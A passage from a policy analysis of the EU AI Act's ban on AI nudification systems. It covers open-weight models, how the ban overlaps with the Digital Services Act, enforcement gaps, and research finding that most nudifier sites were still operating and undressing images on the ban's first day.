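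Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Their developers publish the numerical values that make them work, so anyone can run and alter them on their own computer. A developer can train a model before release to refuse certain requests, but cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw downloaded copies. If the law required the same control that xAI has over Grok, it could in effect ban the open release of capable image models.

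The regulation tries to avoid that result. Corrective measures must be reasonable for the particular system, given how the provider released it, and a provider is not responsible for fakes that require significant technical modification. It is hard to decide what counts as significant. Retraining a model from scratch clearly does. Adding a small file made by someone else is less clear, because a beginner may be able to do it in a few minutes, although making the file took skill.

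A sensible approach would consider what the ordinary user has to do, and would hold whoever packages the altered model as a sexual image tool responsible for it. That person might count as the provider of a system intended to make intimate fakes. But the ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model alone as only a component of a system, so someone who uploads just the extra file could fall outside the ban. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models for similar reasons.

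### Whether to enforce the older rules first

Vergnolle asks whether new provisions are the best response when the EU has not vigorously enforced existing law. X had a duty to assess the risks of its services before Grok's image editing arrived, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest kind of illegal content. If the Commission cannot act effectively in that case, a further prohibition may not change much. She also fears that such a failure would weaken the DSA in disputes over less obviously illegal content.

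This argument is strong for Grok on X because the abuse was public, the platform was large, and the law already required X to consider the danger. The lack of an EU rule about nudification was not the reason X's reports omitted Grok.

The case for relying on existing EU rules is much less persuasive for small websites. Shultz and colleagues argue that these rules apply only after the harm has occurred and depend on victims to find and report the images. They also argue that the strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. The Digital Services Act (DSA) also sets no fixed deadline for removal, unlike the 48-hour rules in the United States and the United Kingdom.

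The researchers searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" such material. That total includes some whose names appeared only in old search results or on pages that may never have held a picture. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They also found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. This finding is more relevant to the ban, because a gateway site directs users to a particular victim but may not be covered, since it does not make the fake itself.

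The two laws also overlap more than Vergnolle's choice between them suggests. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has the power to enforce the AI Act for AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. Under the regulation, it must begin with the platform's own risk assessments and audits under the DSA. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of those reports, the AI Office starts without that information. Enforcing the ban therefore depends partly on enforcing the DSA well.

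Another rule could slow enforcement, because officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. Evidence from the DSA investigation of X may therefore be unavailable for a case about Grok under the AI Act, and the AI Office might have to ask for it again. The office has considerable powers to do so, including inspecting premises and ordering a company to explain how its system works. But the ban applies only from 2 December 2026, so officials cannot use it to punish the company for what Grok did the previous winter.

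### The first days of the ban

The Commission began with the companies that lead people to nudify tools, sending formal questions on 2 December to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether such apps were available or spreading through their services and what they had done to prevent it. It sent the questions under the DSA, which suggests that officials do not see the DSA and the ban as alternatives. The same day it published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to obey the ban for at least five weeks before the final guidelines appear.

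Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that nine of the ten biggest nudifier sites remained accessible from at least two EU countries. The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one site, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline.

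The researchers also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*, says that eight of the ten sites removed some of her clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a box where users confirmed that they had consent. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that a user otherwise needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few pictures are free.

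Because the woman did not exist, the test did not produce the kind of fake that the ban covers. That was the right way to run it, and it hardly weakens the result, since a site that accepts a ticked box cannot distinguish an invented woman from a real one. A test on the ban's first day mainly shows that the operators had not changed their behaviour in advance, although the regulation had been published more than four months earlier. It cannot show whether the ban will work.

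The AI Office cannot deal with all of these sites itself. Its exclusive powers cover systems built into very large platforms and systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities normally handle small sites that run somebody else's model. According to the Austrian Green party, Austria had still not named its authority on 2 December (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI office, which is responsible for many large technology companies, was then only five months old.

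The Commission says that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, so victims do not have to wait for a regulator to take up their case. Someone whose faked picture was shared in a group chat could sue the app's supplier when the person who used the app is anonymous. But the claimant would first have to find out which app it was, and a company outside the EU might ignore the judgment.

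Pressure on the businesses that such companies rely on may work better. Shultz and colleagues propose duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars. They also want search engines to remove all results for a domain once authorities have seized it. Cutting off payments to a site that sells fake nudes would hurt the site without restricting what anyone else can publish. But businesses with these duties could also cut off lawful pornography or sex education to be safe, so the duty should begin when an authority identifies a particular service, and the service should be able to challenge that decision.
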